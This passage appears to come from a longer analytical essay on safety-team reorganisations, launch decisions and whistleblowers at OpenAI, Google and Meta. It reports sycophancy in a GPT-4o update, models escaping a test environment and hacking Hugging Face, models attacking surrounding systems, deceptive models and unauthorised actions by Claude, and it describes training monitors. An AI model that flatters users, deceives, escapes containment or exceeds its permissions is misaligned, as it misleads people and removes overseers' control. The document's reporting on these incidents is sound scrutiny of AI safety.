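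A few weeks later, in August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded another team at the end of July, Preparedness, which assesses catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and then added the company's denial. OpenAI said the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

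Neither side disputes that senior people in existing teams had taken charge of subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and apparently nobody lost a job. They disagree about whether the result is still one team. Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI could answer that Jain has it, but one manager with several specialist groups may have less time to look for risks that fall between them, such as a model that is only moderately good at both hacking and biology but dangerous when it combines the two.

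This arrangement had some precedent. OpenAI had reassigned the first head of Preparedness in July 2024, and by the time his successor left the team in 2025, a spokesperson was describing its work as distributed across several teams. OpenAI hired a new head of Preparedness early in 2026, and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that the post still existed that July. These repeated changes of leader and structure are the kind of disruption Ali's interviewees described, whether or not the team formally closed.

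Cost-cutting doesn't seem to explain these changes, since OpenAI was hiring rapidly for most of this period. A wider change of leadership before an expected initial public offering (IPO) may partly explain them. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the heads of revenue and ethics left in the same month as several other executives, and one source called the departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. So the loss of a safety leader in summer 2026 isn't by itself a sign that OpenAI singled out safety. It is harder to explain the whole sequence since 2024 as part of a pre-IPO change of leadership.

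### Google's transfer out of DeepMind

In August 2026, it emerged that Google would transfer about 90 people from the AI Responsibility team at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to Global Affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Google planned to complete the move in early September. The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a Russian summary of reporting by Quartz.

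The company said it wanted to bring its safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence over models and products. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that some staff feared the team would instead become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

Evaluators need access to a model before release and to the people who built it, and both are harder to get from another part of the company. The move should make the team more independent of DeepMind's leaders, to whom it ultimately answered and whose launches it might delay. But the team now belongs to an organisation whose job includes persuading governments that Google can be trusted with AI, and people there also have reasons to dislike a finding that a model could help someone make a weapon.

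Helen King, the vice president who leads the team, told staff that its work would not change. She said the team would keep its access to DeepMind, its computing resources and its headcount, and that Google would continue to support outside publication of its research. These assurances are unusually specific, so employees will be able to tell within a year or so whether Google has kept them, and outsiders can at least watch what the team publishes.

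### Do embedded staff achieve more than a central team?

OpenAI and Google both said that reorganising would give safety staff more influence, although one moved them closer to the people building its models and the other moved them further away. Each could be right about its own company. But if companies give the same reason for opposite changes, that reason alone is weak evidence of what a change will do.

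The case for embedding ethics staff in product or research teams is strong. A central team often learns about a product late, and its members may not understand the code well enough to propose a practical fix. Engineers are also more likely to listen to a colleague they work with every day than to a reviewer they meet once before launch. Facebook's experience with ranking lends some support to embedding, since the News Feed team could change a formula that integrity staff could only work around.

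But an embedded employee usually reports to someone with a launch date to meet. Merging two departments also changes who settles their disagreements. If safety and research have separate heads, a serious dispute between them tends to go to an executive above both, who at least learns that it exists. Once both report to the same vice president, she can settle it herself. This is faster and often better, but the chief executive may never hear that a safety team asked for more time.

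Some problems also span several product teams. Staff embedded in Instagram's recommendations group might notice harmful recommendations, and staff in its messaging group might notice unwanted messages, without either group seeing that the same adults were finding teenagers through recommendations and then messaging them. A central team can look for patterns across products, which specialists scattered among product teams can't easily do in their spare time.

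Events after the closures give embedding mixed support at best. Changes that companies had already built into their products often lasted. Twitter's decision on cropping stayed in place after the people who had argued for it were gone, and Facebook kept its reduced weighting for reshares of civic and health posts. Work that depended on people continuing to do it was less likely to last. Twitter dismissed the people who might have studied its next algorithm, and OpenAI lost a large share of its AGI safety researchers while saying it was integrating their work.

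This evidence is biased towards failure. Reporters write about a team's closure and the resignations that follow, but rarely about a safety specialist who joins a product team and gets features changed. None of these companies has published a comparison of how many problems its staff found, or how many launches they delayed, before and after a reorganisation. Without one, a company's claim that embedded staff achieve more is plausible but unproven, and the company has an interest in making it.

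A company can combine the two arrangements by placing specialists in product teams while a central safety department decides their pay and promotion. This keeps them close to the work without making them depend on the manager whose launch they may hold up. It costs more, and product managers may resent colleagues they don't control. The company would also need a rule for when the specialist and the manager disagree, which reorganisations of the kind OpenAI and Google announced in 2026 leave unstated.

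## Decisions at AI companies: chatbot behaviour and model releases

Some AI developers do have written rules for disputes between safety staff and managers, but these mostly cover whether a model is too dangerous to release. The developers have had much less guidance on how a chatbot should talk to people. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's manner in April 2025, the staff who noticed a problem could only advise.

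### The GPT-4o update

Developers tune a chatbot partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement.

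Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. In this invented example, the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If it has only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. A developer can therefore make a chatbot more flattering without intending to, by giving more weight to the signal from users.

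Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety evaluations and a small A/B test. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what they called a "vibe check". The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and a week later described this as "the wrong call".

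*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users who got the update were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The return rate had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for the chatbot's tone, found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking. In its own account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests track, but says it launched the update because users liked the model. The two accounts are compatible, since people tend to come back to a chatbot they like.

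Instagram's test of Project Daisy had measured harm imprecisely. OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update had a worse fault, because flattery improved the figures the company used to judge whether the update was good for users. A larger test would therefore have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users complained at once that ChatGPT was absurdly flattering. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It probably acted so much faster than Meta, which took five years to make all teenagers' accounts private, because the fault was obvious to customers and embarrassing to the company. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the previous version was sycophantic too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going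 back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. The promise made testers' doubts a formal part of the launch decision without giving testers a veto.

### Safer answers and the pressure to grow

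In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 its default model. It validated users less than GPT-4o did and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that it was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

OpenAI then analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. The estimate does not show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed, because people with these conditions would use a popular chatbot anyway. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found the worst mental and social outcomes among those who used ChatGPT most, but lonely or distressed people may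 use it more. The finding still matters for how the company sets its targets, because daily use can rise when users become dependent as well as when they benefit.

Some users complained that the new model was colder. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could become friendlier again because the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

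This is decent evidence that managers believed the safety changes had made ChatGPT less appealing, but poor evidence of how much the changes reduced use, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries report no measured fall and OpenAI's competitors were improving at the same time. OpenAI also kept the safety work, including features that encourage breaks and search for signs of self-harm, and let users choose a personality, such as "friendly" or "candid". OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said that the company pays attention to whether users return because it shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That is often true, but with the April update the company had just seen people return for a bad reason.

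### The planned "adult mode"

Altman's October announcement also included erotic conversations for adults. In 2021, OpenAI had prohibited developers from using its models for "adult content" after a dispute over Replika, an app whose users often fell in love with chatbots built on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, had tested the model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicide. Some of her colleagues replied that adults should be free to do as they liked, and Altman made much the same argument for allowing erotic conversations in 2025.

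The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the plan for "Adult Mode". One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees doubted that the feature served the company's mission. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), summarising the Financial Times, reported that investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

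Engineers also had trouble building it. When they trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. The Decoder reports that the software meant to keep children out mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. If that error rate held for all of them, about 12 million could have had access. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10%, apparently for users of all ages.

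Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, was among the opponents of ChatGPT's "adult mode". OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, as The Wall Street Journal first reported. The company says it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague and, according to TechSpot, that the dismissal had nothing to do with any concerns she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*.

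The timing is a reason for suspicion, but outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence behind the complaint. Someone who opposes a product can also mistreat a colleague, and a company can use a real complaint as a pretext for removing a critic. Either way, OpenAI lost a senior opponent of adult mode about two months before it shelved the project.

OpenAI first scheduled adult mode for December 2025, then for early 2026. When it delayed the launch again, a spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to focus on higher priorities, such as the model's intelligence and personality, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. In March the company put the project on hold indefinitely, saying it would first study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment. In September, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026),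 in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

It is unclear which objection mattered most. The advisory board's opposition alone was apparently not enough, since OpenAI kept working on the feature after hearing it. By March, the company also had investors who saw little money in the idea, an age filter that didn't work well enough, and at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Internal critics of adult mode had an advantage over Daisy's supporters because the safer choice also looked better for the business.

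### Meta's rules for romantic chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

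Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The approval process failed, even if nobody intended the result. A reviewer could easily miss a few bad lines in 200 pages, but a company that asks several departments to approve its rules is relying on at least one of them to notice a passage like this.

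Other staff had objected to romantic chatbots much earlier. Internal messages that New Mexico filed in its lawsuit against Meta became public in January 2026. They show that in early 2024 the company's head of child-safety policy argued against letting adults create romantic companions that posed as minors, and that its head of safety agreed. Another employee wrote that staff had pushed for a control that let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI managers had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg.

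Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively. It said that even these messages showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have access to explicit chatbots and that adults should not be able to create underage romantic companions. So he seems to have agreed with the safety staff about the worst uses. The evidence that he rejected the parental control is an employee's description of what other managers said. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it developed a new version with parental controls.

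### How a test result becomes a duty to wait

The rules for releasing a model are more formal. A safety framework sets out dangerous abilities that a model might acquire and what the developer must do if tests find them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the highest level for cybersecurity, "Critical", if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

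OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. At Critical, the next level up, it also needs them during development, because a model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous even before customers use it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company has to wait or restrict its work on the model until they are.

Safety staff at a launch review usually have to argue that safety is worth a delay. An AI safety team whose test crosses a threshold set in advance can skip that part of the argument, because the company has already accepted it. Instagram had set no threshold for how many unwanted messages would oblige it to make teenagers' accounts private, so the growth team could weigh each proposal afresh against lost users.

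People still have to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's internal advisory group still only makes recommendations. Under the version of the framework adopted in April 2025, the chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk, though the board can reverse that decision.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

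OpenAI's framework got its most serious test in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests of a different model, Astra, that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities. It announced this the next day and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the framework required the slowdown and that OpenAI had voluntarily notified the White House.

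OpenAI acted without proof of the danger because it could not rule it out. This reversed the burden of proof that Daisy's supporters had faced. The company's new system for monitoring models in training used the same principle. If software flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Few of the integrity or responsible AI staff described earlier had comparable authority to stop anything.

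OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the company stopped. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, while it made its research systems more secure and tested them, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. It attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results, so the framework was only part of the reason. OpenAI does not say there who made the decision or whether anyone argued against it.

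OpenAI wrote in the statement that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total cost. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. Unlike a two-week pause, monitoring is a continuing expense, and it grows as the company runs more models.

The delay to the product seems to have been fairly short. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level and declared its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records the model's release two days later, four weeks after the company first announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the slowdown, so outsiders can't calculate how many weeks of sales it gave up.

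OpenAI published some evidence for its judgment. In one test, it gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Despite this large improvement, about one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI had to rely on other safeguards to catch them. The tests were OpenAI's own, and it also decided what result was good enough.

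Later that month, OpenAI went further and cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was more prone than earlier ones to deceive and to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

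This fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to let deceptive behaviour block a launch. The decision presumably cost less than withholding a flagship model would have, because customers already had the first Astra. Even so, giving up a planned release is a much clearer sacrifice than adding an optional setting. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for it but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous model reaches the public. A developer with that authority could also choose to release the model.

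### Anthropic's pauses and its weaker promise

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, also slowed down that summer, after its models took unauthorised actions. It paused training in some environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around its tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Meta, by contrast, had not granted much smaller requests for safety staff. The comparison is somewhat generous to Anthropic, which was responding to security failures that had already happened, but it shows how quickly a company can find staff for safety once its leaders treat the problem as urgent.

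Yet only months earlier, Anthropic had weakened its written commitment to pause. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if their abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026, it replaced this promise with a more conditional one. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that a unilateral commitment no longer made sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the new policy that if careful developers stop and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. In exchange, it promised to publish more about the risks of its models and its plans for reducing them.

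OpenAI had added a similar exception when it revised its framework in April 2025. It can adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It did not invoke this exception in its statements on Astra.

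The argument from competition has some force, because if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, one company's pause may protect the public very little and may lose that company its influence over how the technology develops. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause. Meta had reasoned in a similar way about cosmetic-surgery filters. A promise to pause is also most useful when competition makes a company reluctant to do so, because otherwise it might well pause without having promised to.

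Companies can also rewrite these rules to make them stricter. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would revise its framework to cover all of training as well as release. Anthropic has continued to slow down under its looser policy. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said no specific incident had prompted the delay. In the same essay, he called for mandatory outside testing and for legal limits on training or releasing models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards.

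Leaders who want to slow down can do so without a written rule, so the rule matters more to an employee who thinks the company should wait when its leaders disagree. A safety researcher could have pointed to a promise to stop under Anthropic's original policy, but under the new one has to persuade the leadership that the circumstances, including what competitors are doing, justify stopping.

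## What happens to the people who raise concerns

An employee who can't point to a written rule has to persuade somebody, and many never try. *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews that Orr and Davis held with 21 people who work on AI. The interviewees first asked whether something was legal. Many put ethics second, and others called it a "nice to have". People who object to a lawful product therefore probably start out as a minority.

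### From a first report to a way out

Suppose Dana, the reviewer in the earlier example, finds that the hiring software ranks women too low, and the product manager launches it anyway. She tells her own manager, then a director, then a vice president. At each step she goes over the head of someone she still has to work with. After six months, colleagues who have heard the same warning several times stop inviting her to meetings. She can stay and work on something else, resign, keep pressing until the company fires her, or go to a journalist or regulator.

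In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice), and that loyalty makes them keep trying for longer before they leave. Voice tends to work best when managers believe that the speaker might leave and that the loss would hurt.

People who keep raising concerns can become exhausted. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, began having regular breakdowns after about two years at the company and took medical leave, Heikkilä reported in *Responsible AI has a burnout problem* (2022). Ethics staff are prone to exhaustion because they feel responsible for harm they have no authority to prevent. When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024).

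Some people then leave the field. Tech Brew (2026) reported that at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI resigned publicly in one week of February 2026. One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and planned to study poetry.

### Sophie Zhang and Frances Haugen at Facebook

Sophie Zhang joined Facebook in 2018 as a data scientist on a team that dealt with fake likes and comments. Most of these come from people who want to look popular, but she found that governments were using them too. An administrator of the Honduran president's page also ran hundreds of other pages made to look like ordinary people. Facebook lets one user run many pages, so its rules against fake accounts did not stop this. Julia Carrie Wong reported in The Guardian in 2021 that 46,500 of the 59,100 users who liked the president's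 posts over six weeks in 2018 were fake.

Zhang reported the network that August and kept raising it with more senior people. Facebook took nearly a year to remove it. The company took even longer to act on a network that was connected to Azerbaijan's ruling party and was harassing the opposition.

Facebook dismissed Zhang in September 2020, citing poor performance. That reason may be true but incomplete. Her managers had wanted her to concentrate on ordinary fake engagement, her assigned job, and she was neglecting it for work that nobody else had taken on. She turned down a severance payment of about $64,000 because it required her to promise not to criticise the company, and she posted a long memo to her colleagues on her last day.

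Facebook said it fundamentally disagreed with Zhang's description of its priorities and that its specialist teams had already taken down more than 100 networks. That total is consistent with her complaint that the company left small countries until last. Facebook removed the Azerbaijani network weeks after she left. Zhang gave evidence to a British parliamentary committee in 2021, but little is publicly known about her work since then.

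Frances Haugen joined Facebook's Civic Integrity team in 2019, lost confidence in the company after it broke up the team, and copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she resigned in May 2021. With help from lawyers, she gave them to US regulators, Congress and The Wall Street Journal, and she revealed her name that October. Readers could check her claims against what Facebook's own researchers had written, whereas Zhang's account depended much more on her own word.

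Facebook replied that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives. These are fair reasons to discount her opinions about executives' motives, but not the documents. Mark Zuckerberg also wrote that it was "just not true" that the company put profit ahead of safety, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

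The company paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13 in September 2021, soon after the Journal's first articles. It also restricted access to some internal discussion groups about safety, which made another leak less likely but also made it harder for staff to learn what colleagues on other teams had found. The documents later became evidence in lawsuits. Haugen did not return to product work and built a new career on the disclosure, writing a memoir and founding a non-profit called Beyond the Screen.

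### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, Mitchell's co-lead, began over a research paper. Gebru, Mitchell and others had written about the risks of large language models, the kind of software behind today's chatbots. The paper discussed the cost and energy needed to train the models, and the racist and sexist language they could absorb. In late 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove her name.

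Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and ignored newer research on reducing these problems. A reviewer might reasonably object to that omission, but the usual remedy is to revise the paper. According to Ryan and colleagues, Gebru called the explanation a smokescreen for suppressing criticism.

Gebru and Google also disagree about how she left. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and why they had objected, and said she would agree on a leaving date if Google would not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, citing an email in which she had criticised the company to colleagues. Gebru says Google fired her. She had made a conditional offer to leave, but Google chose the day, so "resigned" is at best a partial description.

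Mitchell then used software to search her own email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The company locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her a month later. It said she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company, in breach of its security rules. Mitchell's case, like Haugen's, shows that an employee may need documents to support a complaint but break company rules by collecting them.

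Google appointed Marian Croak to lead its responsible AI work and promised changes to how it reviewed research and handled sensitive departures. Critics saw the dismissals as a warning. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who had helped organise staff protests, said Google's message to critical researchers was "We're not going to tolerate it."

Both women continued their research after leaving Google, where they had founded the team. They and their co-authors still published the paper in March 2021. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is independent of the large technology companies, and Mitchell joined the AI company Hugging Face.

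### Arturo Béjar at Meta

Arturo Béjar was more senior than most internal critics. He was an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021, partly because of how people on Instagram were treating his teenage daughter.

In 2021 he worked with that team to survey about 238,000 Instagram users on whether they had had specific bad experiences in the previous seven days. Roughly one in eight of those under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances. Meta's published statistics gave a very different impression because they measured prevalence, the share of all views that showed content breaking its rules. The company responded that a survey of users' perceptions is different from a measure of prevalence.

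They are, and both can be accurate. Suppose that 0.05% of the posts on an app are abusive and a teenager sees 300 posts a day. The chance that at least one of the 2,100 posts she sees in a week is abusive is 1 − 0.9995^2,100, or about 65%. A company could truthfully report that only one view in 2,000 shows abuse while most of its users see some every week. Prevalence also leaves out private messages, where many of the advances arrive. In surveys, people may misremember when something happened, and those with bad experiences may be more willing to answer.

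On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to the US Senate, Béjar emailed Zuckerberg about the survey and his daughter's experiences. By his account, Zuckerberg never replied, though Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, met with him. Béjar left when his contract ended that month. He went public in 2023 with an interview and testimony to the Senate.

In August 2026 he was the states' first witness in their trial against Meta. He testified that the company's culture had made it "practically impossible" to ship features that dealt with these problems, NPR reported. *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes him as saying, "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months." That fits the history of News Feed, where large changes went ahead when Zuckerberg backed them.

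Under questioning by Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, Béjar conceded that Meta employs hundreds of people to work on safety, including people he considered well qualified. He also conceded that he hadn't worked directly with Zuckerberg during his second period at the company and that, as a contractor, he had lacked access to some resources. He acknowledged that he had helped his daughter set up her Instagram account, which she still has, without knowing what she would face there, and that none of the risks he had worked on had been solved.

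Of these, the limits on his access damage his testimony most, because his account of what Zuckerberg wanted after 2019 is partly inference. Meta can cite his admission about unsolved risks as evidence that the problems are hard, and the states can cite it as evidence that good staff weren't enough.

It is difficult to find a change that Meta made because of the email. The company introduced its Teen Accounts in 2024, but by then it was also facing lawsuits from dozens of states. Béjar has had more influence since leaving, as a key witness against Meta at four trials. He also helped outside researchers test Instagram's safety tools for teenagers in 2025. They found that only 8 of 47 worked fully as advertised, a conclusion Meta disputed.

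### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years, then announced and explained his decision in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

He argued that iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, watching for problems and then improving the safeguards, "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. The method was sensible when a failure meant an offensive answer, but it is harder to defend now that a failure can mean a model breaking into other companies' computers, as happened in July.

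Robinson criticized OpenAI's pace without accusing his colleagues of bad faith. He called them smart and hard-working but wrote that the company takes too little care as it "sprints from one launch to the next," Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. 华尔街见闻's Chinese account of the essay, *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, reports that in his years at OpenAI he had never knowingly met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

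The same account gives one of his examples. After OpenAI tightened its security following the Hugging Face attack, its monitoring software raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut the model down. Someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. Either OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule for such alarms after this incident, or people did not follow it.

The comparison with nuclear power is limited because engineers understand how a reactor can fail much better than anyone understands a large AI model. More backup systems might therefore not cover the failures that matter. Robinson seems to recognise this, because he also wanted new scientific methods for checking that a model behaves safely when nobody is watching, before companies build much stronger models.

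OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It had already announced much of this over the summer, so there is no clear sign that the resignation changed its plans. Robinson thought that pressure for safety had to come from outside the company. He soon reached a larger audience than his safety reports had, and the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed him about the essay, as Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* noted. It is too early to say how the resignation will affect his career.

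### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three people from its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were researchers who had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

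OpenAI said the three researchers it parted ways with had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported that the company referred to a pattern of misconduct but did not say what the information was. The Wall Street Journal reported that the case involved sharing confidential material with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

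The three gave their own explanations on 8 October. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack independently. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting work and that IT had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and the three wrote in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

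They also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information, which had published an article on the subject in September. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the decisions "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

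All three had recently spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. Korbak had written in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) found no reporting that linked these remarks to the dismissals.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI had authorised. An independent investigator needs confidential information, so Korbak could hardly do his job without sharing some, but he could still have shared more than the company allowed. Wang's case, as she describes it, had nothing to do with METR, so it is less likely that either a leak or a purge of critics explains all three cases.

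OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel investigation, but without them, colleagues who work with outside auditors cannot tell what they must avoid. The three wrote that current employees were afraid to speak up. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to have outside safety auditors inside the company, and feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify giving METR less access. OpenAI defended its decision and did not announce any change in response. As with Robinson, it is too soon to judge the effect on their careers.

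### How often companies retaliate

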